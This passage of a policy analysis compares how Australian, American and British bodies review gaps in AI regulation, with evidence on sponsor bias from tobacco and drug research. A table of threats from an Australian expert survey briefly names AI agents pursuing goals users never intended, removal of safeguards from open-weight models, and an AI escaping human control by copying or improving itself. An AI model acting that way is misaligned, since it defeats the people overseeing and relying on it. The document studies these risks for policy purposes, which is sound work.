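The Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (October 2025) reached a similar result. It found the law, together with other legal frameworks, "broadly capable of adapting" to AI products. Treasury proposed small changes, such as clarifying whether software counts as a good or a service and who counts as its manufacturer. It also suggested adjusting manufacturers' defences for when they keep some control of a product after selling it, as software makers often do. Treasury found no need to give the consumer regulator new powers because of AI, and it judged Australian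 protections similar to those in the European Union, Britain and Singapore, or in some cases better.

Most respondents to Treasury were content with the law. A few worried about gaps, including psychological harm from AI products and whether regulators could remove unsafe products from sale. The government's announcement, Treasury's *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), used more confident language than the review. It told Australians that consumer law has "their back" and called the proposals "a handful of minor changes".

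Both reviews depend on others to cover what they leave out. The TGA leaves privacy and cyber security to others, while Treasury relies on "other relevant legal frameworks" and excludes the rules for financial products. By December 2025 the Commission knew of only one other completed review, by the health department. The central bank and the regulator of banks and insurers were monitoring AI but had announced no public reviews.

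### The AI Legislation Stress Test

Good Ancestors started from threats instead of laws. For its *AI Legislation Stress Test*, published on 19 August 2025, the charity asked 64 experts to rate how adequate the government's current measures were against five threats. The experts also estimated how likely each threat was to cause at least moderate harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm could be. Moderate harm meant ten or more deaths, or losses above $20 million, with a separate measure for casualties. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to a government consultation on cyber security, defines the threats:

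| Threat | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | An AI agent pursues the user's goal badly and causes harm through errors or fabrication |
| Unauthorised agent actions | An AI agent competently pursues a goal the user didn't intend |
| Open-weight misuse | Someone removes the safeguards from a model that anyone can download |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | A model gives people specialised knowledge, such as how to build a biological weapon |
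| Loss of control | An AI system escapes human control, for instance by copying or improving itself |

Large majorities of the experts surveyed rated current measures inadequate against every threat. The share was 80% for unauthorised agents and 86% for open-weight misuse, according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), the press release for the survey. It was over 93% for loss of control. The experts thought open-weight misuse and unreliable agents were the most likely to cause harm, and loss of control the most dangerous if it happened.

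The result depends heavily on who the experts were. In the press release, Good Ancestors says they came from leading universities, law firms and AI labs, but doesn't say how it found or invited them. One expert it quotes, Alexander Saeri of MIT FutureTech, also led the study of 200 large companies. A charity that helps organise an AI safety campaign will know many people who share its worries, which adds to the usual risk that worried experts are the most likely to answer.

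A rough calculation shows how much selection could have affected these results. If all 64 experts answered each question, about 60 rated measures against loss of control as inadequate. Suppose half the panel were sympathisers who would have said so regardless. Of the other 32, 28 (88%) still agreed. For unauthorised agents, about 51 of the 64 chose "inadequate", which leaves 19 of the other 32 (59%) under the same assumption. Even with this much selection, a large majority would remain on loss of control, but the majority on unauthorised agents could be modest.

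Each expert also decided what "adequate" meant, a weakness that a better panel wouldn't fix. A specialist in AI may know little about Australian biosecurity or criminal law, whereas the TGA and Treasury can point to the words in a statute that need changing.

The choice of threats also shaped the outcome. All five come from general-purpose AI models or agents, and none falls under a single regulator. The results could not include a biased hiring tool or a faulty scan reader, which existing agencies might handle well. Some of the threats also overlap, since a person can remove an open model's safeguards to get at its dangerous capabilities.

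The press release presents the survey as an answer to the government's call for a gap analysis, and it calls an Australian AI Act the best remedy for dangerous models. The campaigners already wanted such an Act before the survey. Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* scored political parties before the 2025 election and asked them to back both an AI Act and an AI Safety Institute. Greg Sadler, the campaign's spokesman, was the lead author of the Stress Test. Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) had already made the economic case for an AI Safety Institute in January 2025.

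The press release also made the results sound more definite. In *Horizon 2*, severity means how bad the harm would be if a threat came about. The press release says that 42% of experts estimated that access to dangerous capabilities "would kill over 1000 Australians per year" or do over $20 billion of damage without effective regulation. That reads as a forecast, although the experts had rated likelihood separately.

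Sadler agreed, however, that the TGA was best placed to manage AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator to manage AI in aircraft, and said nobody disputed this. His complaint was that no one was in charge of risks from general-purpose models. The press release described both sides of the argument within the governing Labor Party as partly right. Tim Ayres, the new industry minister, favoured a lighter touch based on existing regulators, while his predecessor, Husic, still wanted a comprehensive framework.

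### Why both results can be true

Sadler's concession removes most of the apparent contradiction. Suppose someone uses a chatbot to help plan the release of a deadly virus. The TGA's review doesn't cover this because the chatbot isn't a medical device. Consumer law mainly protects buyers from unsafe or misleading products, and here the product did what the buyer wanted. Criminal law already forbids the attack, so the Commission would probably class it as a harm that the law covers but AI makes more likely. Its first remedies for such gaps are stronger enforcement and higher penalties, which may not deter someone ready to kill thousands. Each agency could truthfully report that its own law works, even though nobody would have to check the model before it is released.

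Together, the agencies' reviews cover only the risks that at least one agency considered its responsibility, so a threat that no agency listed never gets a score. Good Ancestors' catalogue instead left out the risks that a single agency can handle.

The Gradient Institute, a non-profit that researches AI safety and advises on policy, made the fullest argument against reviewing AI use by use. In *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025), it argues that the Commission's draft recommendations would stay the same if "AI" were replaced with some other new technology, such as a form of transport. In the institute's view, that advice suits a technology with fixed abilities that scientists understand and whose effects depend on where people use it. The most advanced AI systems, however, improve unpredictably, do many things their makers never planned, and work in ways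 that even their developers barely understand. An agency that finishes its review in one year may face uses the next year that nobody had thought of.

This objection is strong against a one-off review but weaker against repeated reviews, and the Commission does recommend checking laws regularly. The objection also doesn't lead to Good Ancestors' conclusion. The Gradient Institute said the most urgent need was a national body to study AI and advise the government, not necessarily broad mandatory rules. As a research institute, it might well benefit from public investment in research, but it did not support the AI Act that many other critics wanted.

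Existing law can also address threats that cut across sectors. Anyone who follows an AI system's instructions for making a virus still needs the materials, and Australia's Director of Biosecurity can set conditions on imports of synthetic genetic material without new legislation. This supports the Commission's preference for using existing laws. But an agency would be more likely to think of import conditions if it started from the threat than if it listed uses of AI in its own field, because importing DNA isn't a use of AI.

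The Commission lists biological attacks and loss of control among the possible harms of AI, citing an international scientific report, and then argues that few AI risks are wholly new. Its examples of the four kinds of gap include deepfakes, fraud, privacy and environmental damage, but not biological attacks or loss of control.

### Who has to prove what

If the government must complete a gap analysis before it makes a rule, how long it has to wait depends on what counts as a gap analysis. Nicholas Davis, Sarah Sacher and Edward Santow raised this problem in *Submission to the Productivity Commission* (2025), written for the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. They pointed out that stakeholders and authoritative bodies "differ on what such a gap analysis would entail". They called a comprehensive search like the Commission's, which covers most areas of civil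 and criminal law, Herculean and unnecessary, and proposed a quick study of the greatest risks while work on the guardrails continued.

The Commission's order of work puts the burden of proof on supporters of an AI law, who must show that a gap exists, that amending current law won't close it, and that a technology-neutral law won't either. Until they do, the default is no AI-specific rule. The Commission calls the reviews urgent but sets no deadline, and one review can end with a call for several more, as the TGA's did. Good Ancestors' proposed Act would instead put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to assess their models and put adequate safeguards in place before releasing them.

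Which default is better depends on quantities that neither side has measured. Suppose a set of rules would cost C a year. If existing law really has a gap, which has probability p, the rules would prevent harm worth H a year. Having them in force during the reviews is then worthwhile when

p × H > C

If C is $100 million and H is $1 billion, both invented figures, the rules break even at a 10% chance of a real gap. Someone who thinks H could be a catastrophe will want rules at a much lower probability, and someone who thinks existing law already prevents most harm will want to wait. This calculation leaves out the Commission's best argument for waiting, that reviews can improve the rules. Guardrails drafted without reviews might repeat existing duties, as some would have done for medical devices, and firms would pay twice for the same protection.

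Davis and colleagues complained that the Commission estimated AI would add about $116 billion to the economy over ten years but gave no comparable estimate of the harm. As a start on one, they noted that Australians lost over $2 billion to scams in 2024 and that losses had risen by more than 25% in early 2025, an increase that press reports linked to AI. A quarter of $2 billion is about $500 million a year. This is a fair way to measure risk above the status quo, but it attributes the whole increase to AI. Reported losses had fallen by about a quarter the year before, while AI was also spreading, so other causes clearly matter. The Commission's figure is also uncertain, because the studies it reviewed put the ten-year productivity gain anywhere from 0.5% to 13%. At 0.5%, the benefit would be $26 billion.

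The Human Technology Institute had already proposed its preferred solution to the industry department in October 2024, a flexible law with default definitions and duties for high-risk AI. A quick gap analysis alongside the guardrails would have helped bring that law about. The institute also argues that if the government waits, a crisis may force it to legislate in haste, as Davis and colleagues say Australia has done on online safety and social media. This is one of its stronger arguments, and it doesn't depend on the proposed law.

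### The industry submissions

The Commission relied partly on companies' own accounts to show that the threat of rules can hold back investment. The Australian Information Industry Association described a "wait-and-see" effect. Montu, a medicinal cannabis company, feared overregulation of AI in health care. The bank Westpac said existing rules for financial services would already apply to many uses of AI. Industry groups have made similar arguments in other countries.

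Some of this evidence supports the Commission less than it appears to. MYOB, which makes accounting software, asked for clarity about the guardrails, including when they might arrive and who would bear the legal risk. The government could have provided that clarity by either adopting or dropping the guardrails. Montu also said that having no clear rules creates risks of its own. Davis and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same worry, arguing that a long round of reviews would prolong the uncertainty.

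The Commission reported that opinion was split. Ten bodies, mostly businesses and trade associations such as Amazon and the National Australia Bank, favoured delaying mandatory guardrails until the reviews were complete. Fourteen others disagreed, including unions, children's charities, digital rights groups and Good Ancestors. Three more supported the reviews but had reservations about the pause. One was the Law Council of Australia, whose *Harnessing data and digital technology* backed the gap analyses as a way to find where laws fall short. The Commission was right to weigh arguments instead of counting them, but those who agreed with putting the reviews first were largely those who would have had to comply with the guardrails.

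Critics saw this as regulatory capture. In *Productivity Commission promotes big tech's regulatory agenda over the rights of Australians* (2025), Digital Rights Watch accused the Commission of having "swallowed the AI marketing hype". Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions called the Commission's position "knee-jerk", according to techpartner.news' *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption*.

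The copyright chapter is evidence against a simple version of this charge. AI developers wanted Australia to make it easier to train models on copyrighted work. Scott Farquhar, who chairs the Tech Council of Australia, said that the country's copyright laws were out of step with the rest of the world and that the Commission had recommended changes in 2016. But the Commission's final report called changing the law premature and advised the government to monitor the issue for three years. A body that only wanted to please technology companies would probably have recommended the change. Both chapters fit a preference for waiting before making new law, which helped the companies on guardrails but not on copyright.

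A general preference of that kind can still affect how the Commission presents evidence. In its survey of rich countries, places without AI legislation account for 49% of the group's economic output, places with narrow AI laws for 16%, and places with broad ones for 35%. The Commission concludes that there is no consensus. It could have used the same figures to say that places producing about half the output had already passed some kind of AI law, which would have made Australia look less typical.

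### The National AI Plan and the AI Safety Institute

The government released its National AI Plan before the Commission had finished its inquiry. The plan relied on existing, largely technology-neutral law and dropped the proposed mandatory guardrails, as Scimex's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* reports. The Commission submitted its final report on 10 December 2025 and welcomed the change. Its interim report may have influenced the plan, but Ayres already preferred existing regulators, so it may only have supported a decision he was inclined to make anyway.

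The final report dropped the draft recommendation to pause the guardrails because work on them had already stopped. Instead, the Commission named the guardrails and the European Union's AI Act as examples of regulation that should be a last resort. The draft had allowed AI-specific rules only where technology-neutral ones were "not feasible". The final version also allows them where technology-neutral rules are feasible but can't adequately reduce the risk. Supporters of an AI law still have to make the case for one, but this change makes that somewhat easier.

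Good Ancestors got one of the two things it had campaigned for. The government announced an AI Safety Institute to monitor and test new AI systems, share information about their risks and work directly with regulators. The new institute is also close to the national body that the Gradient Institute wanted. It could look for threats that no single agency would notice, and the Commission expects it to help agencies with their reviews. But monitoring and advice would not create the duty on developers that Good Ancestors thought was missing.

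In January 2026, when the institute had not yet opened, Cyber Daily's *Experts excited by Australian AI Safety Institute opportunities* (2026) reported another Good Ancestors poll of 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy. They were enthusiastic about the institute but warned that too much bureaucracy could put off the best recruits. Some of them may have hoped to work there, so the poll is better evidence about hiring than about whether Australia needed the institute.

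## Official mandates, industry reviews and civil-society replies in the United States and Britain

Australia's Productivity Commission decided for itself to examine AI. Official bodies in the United States and Britain have often started with narrower tasks, such as checking whether agencies followed an order, studying threats to national security or finding rules that slow AI down, and these tasks limit what they can report as a gap.

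### An audit that finds missing steps

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking, to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors and one subsector.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the assessments under its own legal authority. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published that December, compares them with six steps that the auditors drew from federal guidance.

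| Step | Assessments that fully met it | The others |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | All 17 fell short |
| Identify measures that reduce risk | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Match those measures to risks | 0 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

Most assessments described threats, weak points and possible damage, but only one estimated how likely a threat was to succeed. GAO defines the level of a risk as a combination of likelihood and damage, so an agency couldn't complete the fourth step without estimating likelihood. This made it hard to match measures to the most serious risks.

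All of these gaps are missing procedures. The auditors checked whether each agency had done what a risk assessment requires, which they could establish from the document. Suppose an assessment of the water supply lists three kinds of attack, estimates the likelihood and damage of each, and pairs each with a countermeasure. It could pass all six steps even if it left out a fourth, worse attack. To notice the omission, the auditors would have needed their own catalogue of AI risks to the water supply, and they didn't use one.

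The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had given the agencies three categories of AI risk: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install AI. Most agencies said they followed the department's template. The risk that many power companies come to depend on one AI supplier that then goes bankrupt wouldn't fit easily into any of the three categories. An agency that kept to the template might omit this risk, and the audit wouldn't reveal the omission.

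The template also left out likelihood, the level of risk and the matching of measures to risks, which are the steps where the agencies did worst. The auditors therefore made only one recommendation, that DHS improve its guidance. This is convenient for an auditor, since a department can change a form and the auditor can later check that it did. DHS was also among the experts with whom GAO validated its six steps, which makes the criteria fairer to the agencies but less likely to surprise them.

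Some of the missing estimates may have been impossible to make well. Officials told the auditors there was little historical data on AI in these sectors. An agency could satisfy the audit by guessing a probability for each threat, such as 10% a year, but this would not make the infrastructure safer.

DHS agreed with the recommendation and at first expected to finish the new guidance by March 2025. According to GAO, DHS had moved the date to March 2027 by February 2026 because the Trump administration had paused a memorandum on infrastructure security for review. An auditor who checks whether agencies meet their duties has less to check when a president suspends or withdraws those duties, even if the threats stay the same.

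### Changes to the official lists

Governments can also change which risks their own bodies look for. In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the Trump administration told NIST to remove mentions of misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the agency's AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is a voluntary guide that organisations of any size can use to find and manage the risks of their AI systems.

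CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* points out that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation, so that part of the instruction gives NIST nothing to remove. The other two topics are harder to separate from the rest of the text. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists fairness, with harmful biases managed, as one characteristic of a trustworthy system, and its summary includes the environment and the planet among the things AI can harm. NIST could delete a few phrases and keep these ideas, or it could read the instruction broadly and remove them. It was still working on the revision in August 2026.

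If NIST reads the instruction broadly, a company that checks itself against the new version will have nowhere to record that it ignores its data centres' emissions. In the gap formula, the risk is no longer in R, so it can't be in G, however low its coverage. The company may have changed nothing since the year before, when the same check would have shown a gap.

Studies that count mentions could also misclassify the plan. It names misinformation only to have it removed, but a careless coding rule could still record this as a mention of the risk.

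When the British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, it promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the loss of human control. On 14 February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and changed its remit. The technology department said in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team for criminal misuse.

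Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That claim doesn't fit the launch announcement, or the government discussion paper that the AI Safety Institute cited when explaining its approach to testing, which named societal impacts as one of three key areas of risk. Kyle may still have been right about what the staff mostly did. Launch announcements tend to make broad promises, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said its focus had been on security from the start.

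Kyle still included some risks that involve no attacker. In a letter to the chair of the Commons technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the government must not ignore risks from the models themselves. He explained that other parts of his department dealt with bias, through work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a programme that supports ways of reducing discrimination.

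Moving a risk to another team can be sensible, but it makes a gap easier to miss. A reviewer who checks the institute against its new remit won't look for work on bias, and one who checks the department may count the Fairness Innovation Challenge as coverage just because it exists. A reviewer would have to start from the risk itself, rather than either team's list, to find out whether anyone tests the most advanced models for discrimination.

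The institute (AISI) still works on some broader questions under its new name. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes research on societal resilience. Using an official list is also voluntary. The MIT catalogue still includes discrimination, misinformation and environmental harm, so a study based on it can report gaps that an official review would no longer find.

A change of vocabulary can affect a gap analysis. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies still use the old term. An analyst who searches only for "artificial intelligence" could now miss some federal rules and report gaps that don't exist.

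### A search for rules to remove

On 26 September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy opened an inquiry into unnecessary regulation rather than gaps in regulation. OSTP (2025) invited the public to name federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" the development or use of AI, with replies due by 27 October.

The office asked about five kinds of barrier, as ASME's *OSTP Seeks Input on Regulatory Reform to Support AI Innovation* sets out for engineers:

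- rules that assume a human is supervising
- legal concepts that don't fit AI
- unclear rules
- rules that directly limit AI
- organisational problems, such as agencies with too few skilled staff

The request left a little room for people who wanted more government action, because unclear rules and weak agencies could be reasons for new guidance or more staff. But it had no category for harms that no rule covers.

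Before publishing the Action Plan, the government asked for ideas and received more than 10,000 replies. Several large companies complained about a "patchwork" of state AI laws, and CSET found that the plan's proposal on state regulation closely matched their recommendations. The plan then announced the request to identify burdensome rules, which gave the same companies and their associations another chance to make their case. They could be right about the burdens, but the government shouldn't count their second answer as new evidence, since it asked similar people a similar question.

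Many trade groups, including the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Commerce, and think tanks such as the R Street Institute asked the government to override state AI laws and rely on existing standards and rules, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. NetChoice, a trade association, wanted to scrap the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made under Biden, partly because existing law already covered the same areas. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) praised the Action Plan for tackling "conflicting state-level laws and activist-driven overreach".

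These requests affect one another because state AI laws are part of existing law, and some of them cover harms that no federal AI law does. If Congress overrode the state laws, existing law would cover less than it did when the groups called it sufficient. The groups presumably meant general laws, such as those on fraud and discrimination, but then their claim depends on how well those laws work for AI.

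The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a think tank, made the legal argument more fully. It said that technology-neutral statutes already address most harms from AI, and pointed to agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law. Its *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* adds an economic argument for waiting. Because AI's future is uncertain and the costs of a rule can be irreversible, holding back has an "option value", meaning that the government can still act later, when it knows more.

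A hypothetical example shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a rule costs $100 million to introduce and is equally likely to prevent $300 million of harm or none, and a year's study would show which. Introducing the rule now gains $50 million on average, which is half of $300 million minus the $100 million cost. If the government waits and $40 million of the harm happens during the study, it has an even chance of gaining $160 million. That averages $80 million, so waiting is better. But if $150 million of the harm happens during that year, waiting gains only $25 million on average. The case for waiting is therefore strong where harm builds slowly and study will settle the question, and weak where a single event could do most of the damage.

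Campaign groups disputed the premise of the same request. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) rejected the idea that existing laws hinder AI and described them as necessary protection for the people AI affects. EPIC was defending existing laws from cuts and industry groups were arguing that those laws were enough, so neither had much reason to say which laws fail.

### Whether existing law works in practice

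In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, commissioned AWO, a firm specialising in data rights, to examine whether laws that apply to harms from AI also help the people harmed. AWO worked through hypothetical cases to see whether British law would protect people effectively. It concluded that general laws, such as those on data protection and equality, often failed to protect them or give them a workable route to redress.

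AWO and the American industry groups would agree that general law applies to AI, but they differ on what counts as coverage. If a landlord's software rejects tenants because of their race, discrimination law covers the harm on paper. But a rejected tenant who doesn't know that the landlord used software, or can't afford a lawyer, may get nothing from it. There is no gap if coverage means only that a law applies, but there is a large one if it means that people can use the law in practice. British and American law also differ, so AWO's conclusion doesn't by itself refute a claim about American law.

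The finding suited the Ada Lovelace Institute, which used it to argue for stronger regulation. AWO's standard was also demanding, since people with little money struggle to enforce many ordinary legal rights. A fair comparison would include how often the law helps people whom a human official or landlord has treated in the same way. Australia's Productivity Commission recommends this kind of comparison with the status quo.

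The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed Britain's restrictions on decisions that computers make without meaningful human involvement, while keeping safeguards such as the right to contest them. AWO's analysis of data protection therefore describes earlier rules, which were stricter in this respect. The Ada Lovelace Institute has also criticised the AI Security Institute's new remit. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle, Ada Lovelace's associate director, among the experts worried by the new remit.

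### Two lists of catastrophic risk

Official lists differ even among governments that agree on what AI companies should do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares nine frameworks for the most advanced AI models and covers events up to June 2026. Six of the frameworks are state bills, some now law. The others are the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice, the commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic.

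All nine require or recommend that developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and reduce them. They differ on which risks developers must consider. Every state bill covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that an AI system commits with little human control, and most also cover loss of control. The EU also includes risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation and rights violations.

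The thresholds differ too. The current state bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths, depending on the bill, or more than $1 billion in damage. An AI accident that killed 40 people and caused $500 million in damage would fall below all of these thresholds, but it would have counted as at least moderate harm in the Australian survey by Good Ancestors, which set its threshold at ten deaths. Under the EU's approach, disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm can also count.

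The gaps found in California's law depend on which list it is compared with. The law omits manipulation, which is on the EU's list, but it covers almost everything on the lists in the other state bills.

The measures that all nine frameworks share set a low standard for companies. CSIS observes that stricter state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Two of the nine frameworks also came from companies or from talks with them. An analyst who judges the leading companies by these shared measures will find few gaps, because the measures reflect what those companies had already agreed to do.

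Independent testing is the clearest example of what this standard leaves out. New York legislators put it in an early version of their bill and removed it after fierce opposition. California legislators added it and then made it optional, while Illinois made it compulsory. CSIS includes this disagreement in its comparison, so readers can see what the shared measures omit.

### What critics found missing in a congressional report

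Reactions to an official report are a small test of how far critics' interests predict the gaps they find. In December 2024 a bipartisan task force of the US House of Representatives published a 253-page report on AI policy, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. For the news site Tech Policy Press, Iyer and Hendrix (2024) collected fifteen responses in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*. These came from fourteen organisations, because the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law appears twice.

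In the table, an omission counts only if the speaker said the task force had left something out or failed to deal with it. Calls for Congress to pass a law next don't count.

| Organisation | Main field | Omission it named | In its field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | Power and social effects of the AI industry | Meaningful measures against harms such as bias and lost jobs | Yes |
| Abundance Institute | Promotion of new technology | A way to deal with state AI laws | Yes |
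| Access Now | Digital rights | Impact assessments before AI goes into use | Yes |
| Center for Journalism and Liberty | Journalism and market power | Competition policy; the news industry | Yes |
| Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | Civil rights | A ban on biased AI; measures against election disinformation | Yes |
| R Street Institute | Free markets and limited government | A decision on overriding state AI laws | Yes |
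| Common Sense Media | Children and technology | Safety requirements early in development | Unclear |
| American Civil Liberties Union | Civil liberties | None | – |
| Lawyers' Committee | Civil rights | None | – |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | Digital civil liberties | None | – |
| UnidosUS | Latino civil rights | None | – |
| Center for American Progress | Progressive policy | None | – |
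| Center for AI Policy | Catastrophic risks from AI | None | – |
| Information Technology and Innovation Foundation | Innovation policy | None | – |

Seven organisations named an omission, and in six cases it was clearly in the organisation's own field. The exception, Common Sense Media, wanted safer design for users in general, which would help children but isn't specific to them. If calls for further action on the report's subjects also counted, the result would be eight out of nine, because the Lawyers' Committee and the American Civil Liberties Union both asked for stronger civil rights protection.

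This is a high rate, but the fields are broad enough to make a match easy. Access Now also asked for more work on energy use, which isn't obviously a matter of digital rights. A better test would remove the names and ask someone to guess which organisation had made each complaint. A match also doesn't show why an organisation made its complaint. The Center for Journalism and Liberty may have noticed that the task force never mentioned the news industry because it knows the subject, because it wants laws that help publishers, or both.

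Seven of the fourteen named no omission. One of these was the Center for AI Policy, which might have been expected to name one because it campaigned on catastrophic risks. It praised the task force for recognising that some risks are truly new. An organisation that wants to work with the next Congress has a reason to avoid criticising the previous Congress's report.

The critics' aims show most clearly in how they read the same pages on state laws. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation thought the task force had highlighted the benefits of a single national framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute complained that it "completely punts" on the issue. The American Civil Liberties Union concluded from the same discussion that Congress should avoid unnecessarily limiting what states can do. Thierer saw a gap because he wanted Congress to override state laws, but someone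 who wanted the states left free to act could welcome the same lack of a decision.

The sample can't show how common any of this is. Iyer and Hendrix requested some comments by email and found others online, and they don't say how many organisations they asked or left out. Nobody in the sample speaks for an AI company or a trade association. Six of the fourteen organisations work mainly on civil rights, civil liberties or digital rights, so complaints about bias were likely. Some responses are extracts from longer statements, which may list other omissions. Tech Policy Press discloses that Courtney Radsch, who wrote the Center for Journalism and Liberty's response, sits on its board.

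Several groups had made similar complaints about the Senate seven months earlier. Chuck Schumer, then its majority leader, had held nine closed forums on AI with innovation as his stated "North Star", and in May 2024 his working group published a roadmap for legislation. Critics responded within days with a "shadow report". In *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy* (Hendrix, 2024), four of the shadow report's writers explain what they thought the senators had missed.

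Their answers closely reflect their work. Sarah West of the AI Now Institute named competition, and Paromita Shah of Just Futures Law, which works on immigration, named the use of AI in decisions to detain or deport people. Nasser Eledroos of Color of Change, a racial justice group, described wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition. Cynthia Conti-Cook of the Surveillance Resistance Lab pointed to the courts and to how governments buy technology.

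The writers assembled the shadow report quickly because they already had the material, some of it from ten years of work. They hadn't derived their list of risks from the roadmap, so the mismatch is no surprise. But some of their complaints are easy to check. West, for example, said the senators had no real answer to the concentration of the AI market in a few companies. The House task force's report that December left competition policy to an appendix of subjects for later study.

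## Evidence on sponsor effects from medicine, tobacco research and company ratings

Fourteen responses to one House report are too few to test statistically whether an organisation's interests affect the gaps it finds. Gap analyses of AI are also too few, and they cover such different subjects that they are hard to compare. Researchers have run such tests in medicine and on tobacco, where many sponsored and independent studies address the same question. Finance researchers have a method for working out why ratings of the same company disagree, and analysts could adapt that method to AI.

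### Reviews of passive smoking

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles on whether secondhand smoke harms health. Of these, 39 (37%) concluded that it does not.

| Authors' ties to the tobacco industry | Reviews | Found no harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | 31 | 29 | 94% |
| No known ties | 75 | 10 | 13% |

Of the reviews by authors with industry ties, 29 of 31 (94%) concluded "no harm", compared with 10 of 75 (13%) of the rest. The share is about seven times as high, and the odds are about 94 times as high. Barnes and Bero's own odds ratio, adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, is 88. Of all the factors they examined, only the industry tie was associated with the conclusion. In a talk summarised in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Bero said industry-sponsored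 reviews were "almost 90 times more likely" to find secondhand smoke harmless, a figure that compares odds rather than shares.

Like a gap analysis, a review article contains no new data. Its authors decide which published documents to include and how to interpret them, so two teams with access to the same documents can reach opposite conclusions. Comparing industry-funded reviews with others can't show whether the industry changed its authors' minds or hired people who already doubted the danger.

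The tobacco industry also tried to change the standard of proof. The National Academies report that it promoted research rules requiring a larger effect to establish harm than to establish a benefit. Suppose passive smoking raises deaths from a disease from 10 to 12 a year per 100,000 people. A strict rule might dismiss an increase of one fifth, but among 10 million exposed people that increase would mean 200 extra deaths a year. The commissioner of a gap analysis could similarly influence its findings through the choice of threshold.

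### Why good methods don't remove the effect in drug trials

There is more evidence on drugs and medical devices, and it shows a much smaller effect. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, covers 75 papers that compare industry-sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 60 of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 76 of 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. Lundh and colleagues rate the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. The workshop summary of Bero's talk gives the 1.27 figure as "about 30 times more likely", apparently a mistake for 30%.

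Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other trials on four standard checks of trial quality: whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, concealed the assignments, kept track of the patients and reported the outcomes they had planned to measure. Sponsored trials did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment.

These checks establish whether researchers answered their question properly, but not whether the question was fair. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Suppose a new painkiller helps 50% of patients, an older rival helps 55% and a placebo helps 30%. A perfectly run trial against the placebo will favour the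 new drug, and doctors may never learn that the older one is better.

A sponsor can also influence how a trial's results are interpreted and whether they are published. In sponsored studies, the conclusions agreed with the results less often than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). Unfavourable trials may not be published at all, and checking the quality of published papers won't reveal them. According to the National Academies, internal company documents revealed 19 industry-sponsored trials of the drug gabapentin for nerve pain, seven of which went unpublished.

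Bero, who also worked on the Cochrane review, complained that no standard tool for assessing drug and device studies counts industry sponsorship as a risk of bias (Medical Xpress, 2017). A quality check that covered only the procedure of an AI gap analysis would have the same weakness. Even if two careful coders with public data and a clear coding rule agree on every score, the catalogue may still omit the risk that would embarrass the sponsor.

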